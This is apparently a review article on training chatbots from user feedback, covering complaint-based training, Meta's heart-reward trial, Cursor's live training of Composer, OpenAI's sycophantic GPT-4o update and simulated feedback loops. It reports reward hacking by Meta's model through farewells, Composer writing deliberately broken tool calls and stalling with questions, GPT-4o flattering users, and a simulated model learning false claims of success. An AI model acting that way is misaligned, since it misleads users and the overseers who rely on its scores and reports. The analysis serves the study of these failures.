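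| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Informed answers | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Across both collections, training on informed answers worked better than training on fresh answers to random requests in three of four comparisons on the short questions, but worse in all four on the long ones. Training on informed answers even made Vicuna worse on WildBench than it was before training.

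One explanation from Liu and colleagues is that WildBench's questions spell out what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. The training method makes this plausible, because it pairs a user's first request with an answer that fits their second message. If someone asks for a cover letter and then mentions that they have worked in Spain, the model is trained to answer the first request with a letter that mentions Spain. Many of the training examples may also have contained no complaint. In the hand-marked conversations, only 61% of the messages that the language model identified as feedback contained any feedback.

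### The reply: repairs that the judge missed

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that users' complaints greatly improve a model's answers and that automatic judges don't detect the improvement.

The researchers introduced the faults themselves so that they could be sure whether a revision had fixed them. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash make four faulty copies of each. One copy swapped a cause with its effect, one left out an essential detail, one replaced a name or number, and one reversed a piece of logic. In one case, a command for deleting inactive accounts lost the word "inactive" and would have deleted every account. The group's annotators checked 64 of the altered answers and confirmed that 92% were wrong.

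Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the complaints, in the style of someone typing in a hurry. Then Gemini and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, each revised every spoiled answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. Gemini repaired 86% of the answers without the complaint and 96% with it. Qwen3-8B repaired fewer than half without it and about 80% with it.

Those complaints included the right answer. In a smaller test, complaints that said only that the answer was wrong still raised the share of answers repaired by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. But when the error was a swapped cause and effect, the large model repaired fewer answers after such a complaint.

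The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations, after a model filtered out those that seemed to reflect one person's taste. The share of problems fixed rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

The figures for real conversations are much weaker evidence. The researchers had no correct answers to check against, so an LLM judge read the complaint and decided whether the revision dealt with it. This favors a model that has seen the complaint, and its revision could pass even if the user was mistaken. When annotators checked 63 of these decisions, their agreement with the judge was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. For the deliberate errors it was 0.81. The best evidence that complaints help therefore comes from deliberate errors, where the complaint was designed to be right.

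The LLM judge then compared the two revisions directly, without seeing the complaint. On real conversations, it chose the large model's uninformed revision in 55% of cases and the informed one in 33%, and rated the rest as ties. The small model's results were similar. In cases where only the informed revision had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

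Some of those "fixed" answers may not have been fixed, because the cases were selected using the unreliable measure. But the judge also made many mistakes on the deliberate errors, where the measure was reliable. The judge picked the repaired answer in 55% of cases for the large model and 81% for the small one.

In an easier test, the judge could recognise the errors, choosing o3's original answers over the spoiled copies at least 96% of the time. Those pairs differed only in the error, whereas a model that revises an answer without being given a complaint often changes the tone and layout too. The judge seems to have rewarded the more polished style and overlooked the error.

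The judging model may also have lacked the knowledge to see the mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's revisions. Gemini picked the repaired answer 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without help, but 72% of the time when it had needed the user's complaint to fix it. A model that wrongly believes a bridge opened in 1923 is unlikely to correct the date, and may also mark down an answer that does.

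### What remains of each argument

Liu and colleagues compared a complaint with a fresh attempt by a stronger model, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared two attempts to repair the same flawed answer. A complaint can be very useful for repairs and still add nothing when a stronger model can already answer correctly. The second comparison matters more to a company that makes one of the best models, because it may have no stronger one to use.

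The reply gives good reason to distrust Liu and colleagues' comparisons of answers, since a reward model may also score a polished answer above a corrected one. But it doesn't fully explain the results, because the informed answers still didn't score higher when Liu and colleagues showed their reward model the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also expect their findings to hold for training, but they didn't train a model. The losses on WildBench therefore still hold, at least for two small, now old models, though GPT-4's preferences as a judge may have exaggerated them.

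Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, did improve WildBench scores by training on complaints, but they used them differently. They paired each answer that had drawn a complaint, as the bad example, with a new answer from the model in training, as the good one, and trained on these pairs using direct preference optimisation. In the best results, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 48.7 to 52.5, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model from 55.1 to 58.4. Harmful and toxic output did not increase in tests.

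Showing the model the complaint when it wrote the good example made little difference. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the content of a complaint adds little, and suggests that the complaints mainly helped by identifying bad answers. Users may not have been necessary even for that, since the method produced similar gains on a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated the answers.

Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse, using praised answers as the good examples and the model's own answers as the bad ones. After two rounds, the smaller model's score had fallen to 37.9. The training procedure is a likelier cause than the praise, because the score fell further, to 25.9, when the good examples came from GPT-4's ratings instead.

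### Learning from the next message without ratings

All these training methods need someone or something to decide which messages are complaints. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid this step, and they don't need a rating, a reward model or a rewritten answer either. Their method works as follows:

1. The developer takes a request, the answer and the user's next message from a stored conversation.
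2. The model in training reads the request again, this time with the next message attached and a note that it comes from later in the conversation.
3. Without writing a new answer, the model goes through the old one token by token. It calculates how likely it would be to write each token with the later message in view, and how likely without it.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the later message raised its probability, and less likely if the message lowered it.

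The score for each token is

$$A = \ln\frac{\text{probability with the next message}}{\text{probability without it}}$$

In the bridge example, suppose the model gives "1923" a probability of 60% before it sees the correction and 3% after. The score is $\ln(0.03/0.60)$, or about −3.0, so training makes "1923" much less likely. If "opened" has a probability of 90% both times, its score is zero and training doesn't push it either way. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer. The method is a form of *self-distillation*, because the model that has seen the correction teaches the same model without it.

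If the user changes the subject, the scores stay close to zero. When someone asked for an email and then typed "What is 27\*4?", the model learned almost nothing from the exchange. The developer therefore doesn't have to separate feedback from other messages first.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. On IFEval, where a program checks whether the model followed instructions, its score rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, or about six more of the 541 prompts answered correctly. Scores for knowledge, creative writing, and mathematics and coding also rose slightly.

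The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding questions. When the researchers used randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B's gains shrank to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 on IFEval, and its score on the hard questions fell by 0.6.

These gains are small, but they can't have come from copying a stronger model, since the model was its own teacher. Copying the old ChatGPT answers in the conversations would not have produced the gains either. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%.

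Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. They ran the same method on Qwen3-8B with 15,000 other examples of real feedback, and the model scored lower than before on all four of their tests. Either the different data or their choice to train a small set of added weights might explain the conflict. It is unclear how reliably the method works until someone runs both versions side by side.

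The method also depends on the model interpreting the user correctly. If a confident user gives a wrong date and the model accepts it, training will spread the mistake. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish helpful users from those who want to make the model unsafe.

### Faults that matter to everyone and personal preferences

Even a sincere and accurate complaint can be bad training data for a model that many people share. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The first recipe wasn't wrong, and most people who ask for pasta don't want a vegan dish. Their filter classified only 48% of real complaints as relevant to other people asking the same question. Liu and colleagues trained without such a filter, which may help explain their poor results on long questions.

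Li and colleagues make a finer distinction by splitting each message into separate points, which the model sorts into three categories. A point is a *fix* if an answer must include it to be fully correct, and fixes should change how the model answers everyone. If an answer could be fully correct without it, the point is an optional refinement. The third category covers anything that gives no usable lesson, such as a new request. If a user writes "It opened in 1932, and explain it with a kitchen analogy. Also write me a poem", the date is a fix, the analogy is a refinement and the poem is neither.

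In the real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points as fixes, 43% as refinements and 38% as unusable. A second model agreed with about 84% of a sample of these labels. By this count, only about a fifth of the points users make after an answer should change the model for everyone.

Li and colleagues train two small sets of added weights. The first learns the fixes by self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The second uses the request and the draft answer to decide whether a refinement would help. It has no other information about the individual user. In one test, it had the model shorten an email to a manager and put two questions into a list.

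| Qwen3-8B after training on real feedback | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 |
| Self-distillation on whole messages | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| Fixes only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 62.2 |
| Fixes, with refinements kept separate | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 |

Separating fixes from refinements clearly helped in this experiment. The evidence that refinements do harm when they enter the model's default behaviour is less clear. When the first set of weights learned both fixes and refinements, Qwen3-8B scored 82.9 on IFEval, lower than with fixes alone. But a second model, Ministral 3, did slightly better with both (67.6) than with fixes alone (67.3).

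A model that serves only one person should learn that person's preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, an LLM judge preferred the trained model to the original in more than 85% of comparisons. Real users would probably teach the model more slowly. Li and colleagues found that simulated users' first reaction to an answer was specific and clear enough to act on in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users. Tests with simulated users therefore probably overstate how well these methods work.

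Separating faults from preferences also doesn't identify false corrections. If the model hasn't learned when the bridge opened, it can't determine whether "1932" is a fix or the user's mistake. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma". Feedback that differs greatly from what a model has learned may be either the most valuable kind or worthless.

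In one method, the model predicts what a good answer would need, and researchers measure how far users' feedback departs from that prediction. Feedback close to the prediction can train the model to answer directly, while feedback far from it trains a separate critic that comments on draft answers. This limits the damage from bad feedback but doesn't establish whether the user or the model was right. If they disagree about a date, the developer could look it up.

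### Mouse movements and gaze

Most users who dislike an answer don't say so, but how they read it may still reveal their preference. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* reports a study in which 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk asked chatbots 1,336 questions on topics they wanted to learn about. The workers either rated single answers or compared two side by side. About ten times a second, the study's website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

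A reward model given only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 55% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Workers tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read more of it. The mouse data was more useful than the gaze data, partly because readers have to scroll through long answers. Accuracy was 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data.

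The 64% accuracy is probably too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later used to test the predictions. Accuracy was 61% when they used every measurement, which required no selection.

They also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and GPT-4.1 mini graded the results from 1 to 10. Compared with the same models before this training step, predictions from text alone raised the average grade by 0.12, and predictions that also used the mouse raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze to the mouse data reduced the gain to 0.19. The workers' stated choices raised the grade by only 0.11, but the researchers used a different training formula for those, so this doesn't show that mouse movements are better evidence than a direct answer. Grading by an LLM also has the weaknesses that Don-Yehiya and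 colleagues describe.

Unlike an ordinary reward model, this one needs a person to read each answer first, so a developer would have to keep recording users to use it. The workers had agreed to the recording, and the study stored positions on the screen but no video. The researchers warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

Mouse tracking is more tempting for companies because it worked better and needs no camera. Users would be unlikely to notice it, and it could show which sentence they lingered over in an answer about an illness or a debt. To collect enough of this data, a company would have to record how people read even when they choose not to rate anything.

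## Live deployment: Meta's trial, coding assistants and the GPT-4o update

The controlled tests usually used a language model or a reward model to measure whether feedback had helped. A company with its own chatbot can instead release the retrained model and see how users react, but user reactions are then both the training data and the test.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial on Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. Users could press and hold an answer to give it a heart, and did so for about one answer in 1,000. The researchers wanted to know whether they could train a model to earn more hearts without making it less helpful or less safe.

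They chose hearts over thumbs because hearts better predicted who would come back. New users who hearted a share of answers 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in their second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. The calculation adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. But someone who likes a chatbot will probably both leave hearts and return, so this doesn't show that earning a heart brings anyone back.

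The researchers then trained a reward model to predict how likely a user was to leave a heart on an answer. They used 1 million answers from real conversations, labelled positive if the user had left a heart and negative otherwise. At the natural rate, only about 1,000 would have had hearts, so the researchers raised the number to 100,000. Because even satisfied users rarely leave hearts, the reward model learned what prompts people to leave one, which is much narrower than what they find useful. In later conversations, a randomly chosen answer with a heart had an 85% chance of scoring higher than one without.

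Reward models are usually trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, but hearts come from separate conversations. To check whether this mattered, the researchers discarded one answer from each pair in a public set of paired judgements. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs.

Meta had already run A/B tests on ten versions of its model, none of them trained directly to earn hearts. Han and colleagues used the reward model to score each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the change in hearts in the A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A developer could therefore use the score to predict, before release, whether a new version will earn more hearts. However, ten versions is a small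 sample, and the score may predict less well once a developer trains a model to raise it.

For the trial, the researchers trained three versions of Llama 3 that differed only in how much weight hearts received. Two other reward models, trained on annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). At each step, the model wrote four answers to a prompt and was then trained on the one that scored best. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least 1 million prompts.

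| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts in training | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and by 28% with the aggressive one. The larger increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller one is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million answers. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user may leave dozens of hearts.

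### What the extra hearts cost

Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's score has no natural zero, but the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gaps in score into preference rates. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The moderate version scored 0.07 below, which means they would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time.

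Safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points with the moderate version and 1.3 with the aggressive one. People seldom leave a heart on a refusal, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, so the reward model tended to score refusals lower. The researchers tried to filter such examples out of its training data, but this helped little, and they relied on the separate safety score to limit the problem. They write in the introduction that the models gained hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which overstates the results, especially for the aggressive version.

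The clearest change was that answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, although their average length hardly changed. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to end the conversation. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice to chat and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly.

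This is *reward hacking*, which means raising a measured score without serving the measure's purpose. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average answer to receive one. The model can therefore raise its score by saying goodbye, even if the conversation wasn't pleasant.

But the farewells probably explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If answers with "bye" receive twice as many hearts as average, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Farewells without that word may also have contributed, but most of the increase presumably came from the warmer tone.

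A warmer tone may be a real improvement for someone who wants company, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. But the researchers found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and considered it useful only for tone and style. A chatbot that wrongly says the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923 may earn more hearts if it also praises the user's question.

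Hearts also record only approval, so their number would rise even if the new tone annoyed ten people for each one it delighted. The share of answers that received a heart rose only from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if leaving hearts caused people to return at the rate the researchers estimated for new users, that increase would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%. The trial therefore gives no reason to think that the extra hearts noticeably changed how many people came back.

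Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. A goodbye would then earn a reward at the end of a conversation but not at the start. This should stop the crudest tricks, though it depends on a helpfulness score that also has weaknesses.

### Code that users keep

If a programmer accepts a suggestion that is wrong, the program may crash or she may have to rewrite the line. This gives her a reason to judge suggestions carefully, which someone leaving a heart doesn't have. Acceptance is a behavioural signal, and it is closer than a heart to the outcome the user wanted.

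Cursor trained Tab, its model for suggesting edits, on these acceptances and rejections so that it would not produce weak suggestions. A separate filter to hide them would have been simpler, but Cursor wanted to use what Tab had learned about code. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis which found that GitHub Copilot used such a filter, based on 11 facts such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion.

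The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303. Programmers would get as much help as before, but unwanted suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487. A model could also raise its acceptance rate by making only the safest suggestions, but users would then accept fewer suggestions in total.

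The gains for Composer, Cursor's model for longer tasks, were smaller. Jackson and colleagues reported in March 2026 that, in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, live training made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. If 100 in 1,000 exchanges had led to a dissatisfied follow-up before, about 97 would afterwards. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may itself have pleased some users. These figures describe an older model, as Cursor has since moved on to Composer 2 and then Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

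Cursor can release a new version every five hours, so small gains can add up. Before each release, it runs its own tests to catch any serious decline that users' reactions didn't reveal. Cursor trains on live use because a simulation can reproduce a computer fairly well, but not the person giving the instructions.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Live training also gave Composer opportunities for reward hacking. The model calls tools to read files or run commands, and some of its calls don't work. Cursor originally left attempts with broken calls out of the training data, and Composer learned to write broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

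A small example shows why broken calls could increase Composer's reward. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task. An honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken call that Cursor throws away scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call then scores −1, so an honest attempt becomes the better choice.

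In the other, subtler case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward didn't discourage it from asking too often, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's simplified reward deliberately gives zero for doing nothing, because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, whereas someone who has asked Composer to do a job still needs it done.

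Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done. They write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. In both of their own examples, the reward failed to capture what users wanted, and in the second the company found the problem only through monitoring. A programmer can also keep code with a security hole that nobody discovers for months, and until then the code would count as a success.

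Feedback may be more useful when it comes later. Most Composer users respond to a suggested edit within an hour. As coding models take on longer jobs, Cursor expects users to respond less often, but to a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

### How OpenAI released a flattering GPT-4o

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job or start a business can't test the advice the way a programmer can run code. By 2025, many people were asking ChatGPT deeply personal questions like these, a use that OpenAI says had not been a primary focus. In April of that year, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The changes included better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

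*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the decision, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company made many candidate versions, narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some of its users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure at OpenAI.

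OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some of them thought this one felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers didn't explicitly flag *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became part of the formal results.

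None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022 for its own models. The results mostly looked good. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted favourably, despite its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

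### Known facts and likely causes

OpenAI knew what it had changed, how the model had done in its tests, and that the released model flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. It was much less sure which change was responsible. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller and more cautious account on May 2, it wrote that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so in general.

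It is easy to see how changes that are harmless separately could do this. Imagine that a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a frank one on the main signal but 3 points more on users' ratings. If the ratings make up a fraction $w$ of the total reward, flattery gains

$$3w - (1-w) = 4w - 1$$

which is positive only when $w$ is above 25%. Now let the ratings start with a weight of 10%, and let each of two changes add another 10 percentage points. Either change alone brings the weight to 20%, and frank answers still win. Both together bring it to 30%, and training begins to favour flattery. These numbers are invented, but they show why testing each change separately might not have revealed the problem.

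Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite than OpenAI about the cause. They report that the teams examining HH traced the problem to too much weight on conversations users had liked. This may well be right, but neither of OpenAI's accounts compares the released model with one trained the same way without users' ratings, which would settle the question. Meta's trial was better designed in this respect, because its three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. It showed that rewarding users' approval can by itself make a model more effusive, though it didn't measure sycophancy.

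Training on users' ratings may also produce more flattery than training on annotators' ratings. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A user who asks about their own business plan may hope to hear that it is brilliant, whereas an annotator reading the same plan has no stake in it.

An A/B test that measures approval can't correct a bias that users' tastes introduced into the training data, because users apply the same tastes in the test. If they like flattery, their feedback will favor a flattering model in both training and testing. Only a measure that doesn't depend on their approval would show whether the model had improved or only become more flattering.

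### Complaints about a model that users had liked

Users' ratings had probably helped to create the fault in HH, and their complaints helped expose it. As soon as HH was public, people complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". OpenAI monitored user feedback and its internal data over that weekend, and in its first account it thanked those who had spoken up.

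The people who complained may not have been the ones who had liked the model in the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and a test on a small number of ordinary users might include very few of them. An average can also hide strong objections from a minority. If 60 users in 100 are slightly happier with a new version and five are appalled by it, the average rating will probably rise.

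The same user could also have given a flattering response a thumbs-up and later complained about the flattery. A compliment is pleasant on first reading, when the user might rate it, but becomes suspicious when the chatbot praises everything or other people post screenshots of it praising nonsense. Cooper and Zafiroglu had objected that ChatGPT's buttons keep users from seeing what others think. On social media, users could compare answers and test the chatbot with deliberately bad ideas, and they explained in their posts what was wrong.

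Some of the early warnings came from delighted users. In March, before HH, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. A system that counted these users' reactions would have recorded a success, but Altman asked colleagues to look into the messages because of what they described.

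The rollback also left some sycophancy in ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, and described its behaviour as more balanced. But Altman had written that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it.

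Some of the consequences may have been grave. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases what effect any one update had, and people in such a state might have become ill anyway. Ratings would be a poor way to find such cases. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 100,000 people, that would be about 70, too few to noticeably change the average rating even if all of them disliked the model, and some may have liked it very much.

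### Measuring sycophancy directly

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good, to pay more attention to its testers' impressions, and to sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release. It also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In August 2025 it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of ChatGPT's long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer at the time.

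The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when HH came out, but OpenAI did not require a test for it. The most concrete change was that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training GPT-5, which was released that August. On a fixed set of conversations, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052.

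A fixed test of this kind shares a weakness with Meta's hearts. If a similar scorer judges both the training and the test, the model may learn to avoid only the flattery that the scorer recognises. OpenAI's early measurements from live use are more reassuring, and they don't depend on whether users enjoyed being flattered. In a random sample of answers, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

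OpenAI also worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update in October 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the desired behaviour. Expert judgement is a sensible addition to user feedback here, because a user in distress may not notice that a comforting answer is a bad one.

OpenAI's written rules for its models have changed less than its training. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed a new version of the Model Spec in November and found it similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice.

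### The demand for warmth

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. Within days, Altman said GPT-4o would return for paying customers.

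Vocal users made OpenAI withdraw an overly agreeable model in April and bring back a model from the same family in August. Public complaints therefore aren't necessarily a better guide than ratings. A complaint can identify a fault, but it can also express a preference that other users don't share or an attachment that may not be good for the user.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to listen. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told employees that the company was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. So the measure that had favoured HH in the A/B test still mattered to the company.

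OpenAI eventually responded mostly by letting users choose. The people who missed GPT-4o had said they liked its conversational style and used it for creative work. OpenAI (2026) says this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offer a choice of styles such as "Friendly" and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. This treats warmth as an individual preference, much as Li and colleagues separate refinements from fixes, so a user who wants a cheerful chatbot can have one without making it cheerful for everyone.

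A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, and a friendly one can still tell someone that a café for soggy cereal will fail. But a user who asks for more warmth may also be asking, perhaps without realising it, for a chatbot that agrees more. OpenAI's August measurements of GPT-5 predate the new settings, so they can't show whether the settings make the chatbot agree more.

The controls didn't satisfy everyone. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this could be about 100,000 people. Some users complained that GPT-5.2 was colder, partly because of added safeguards that discouraged the relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. Thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived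 during a live interview with Altman.

This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people would have preferred GPT-4o, because the company had restored it only for paying customers, who had to select it themselves. It also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to those who chose it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that GPT-4o remained available through the API after it left ChatGPT. Some users began building their own versions of it through the API.

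## Simulations: what happens when a model keeps learning from its users

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o within days, and Meta's trial compared versions that had already finished training. By contrast, a company that keeps retraining its model on users' reactions creates a loop. The model answers, users react, some of the answers become training examples, and the retrained model writes the next answers. A mistake in choosing the examples therefore affects the answers the company chooses from next time.

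Researchers often use simulated users, which are language models told to play customers or people seeking advice, to see where such a loop leads. Repeating the experiments on the public would be expensive and could expose people to any harmful behavior the model learned.

### How a loop can improve a model and then spoil it

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 30. Users thank it for 90% of the successes. They also thank it for 40% of the failures, because they are polite or haven't noticed the problem. If the company trains the model on every attempt users thanked it for, the training examples will be 27 successes and 28 failures.

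More than half of the examples are bad, but that is still better than the model's own record of 70% failures. If the retrained model reproduced the mix in its examples, it would succeed 49% of the time. Further rounds would help too, because each one changes the ratio of successes to failures in the same way:

$$\frac{\text{successes}}{\text{failures}} \text{ after} = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{failures}} \text{ before} \times \frac{\text{share of successes thanked}}{\text{share of failures thanked}}$$

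Here the last fraction is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, so the model keeps improving as long as those shares stay the same.

They may not, because some failures earn more thanks than others. Suppose that in 20 of the 70 failures the model falsely says it has finished the job, and users always thank it. In the other 50 it admits that it failed, and users thank it 16% of the time. That still makes 28 thanked failures in the first round, but the later rounds go differently:

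| Rounds of training | Successes | False claims of success | Admitted failures | Attempts that earn thanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 49% | 36% | 15% | 83% |
| 2 | 53% | 44% | 3% | 92% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 95% |
| 12 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 97% |

At first, training mainly removes the admitted failures, and the model gets better. Then false claims slowly replace successes, because users thank the model slightly more often for false claims than for successes. By round 12 the model succeeds no more often than it did at the start, but a company that only counted thanks would have seen improvement in every round.

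### A shopping assistant that trains every night

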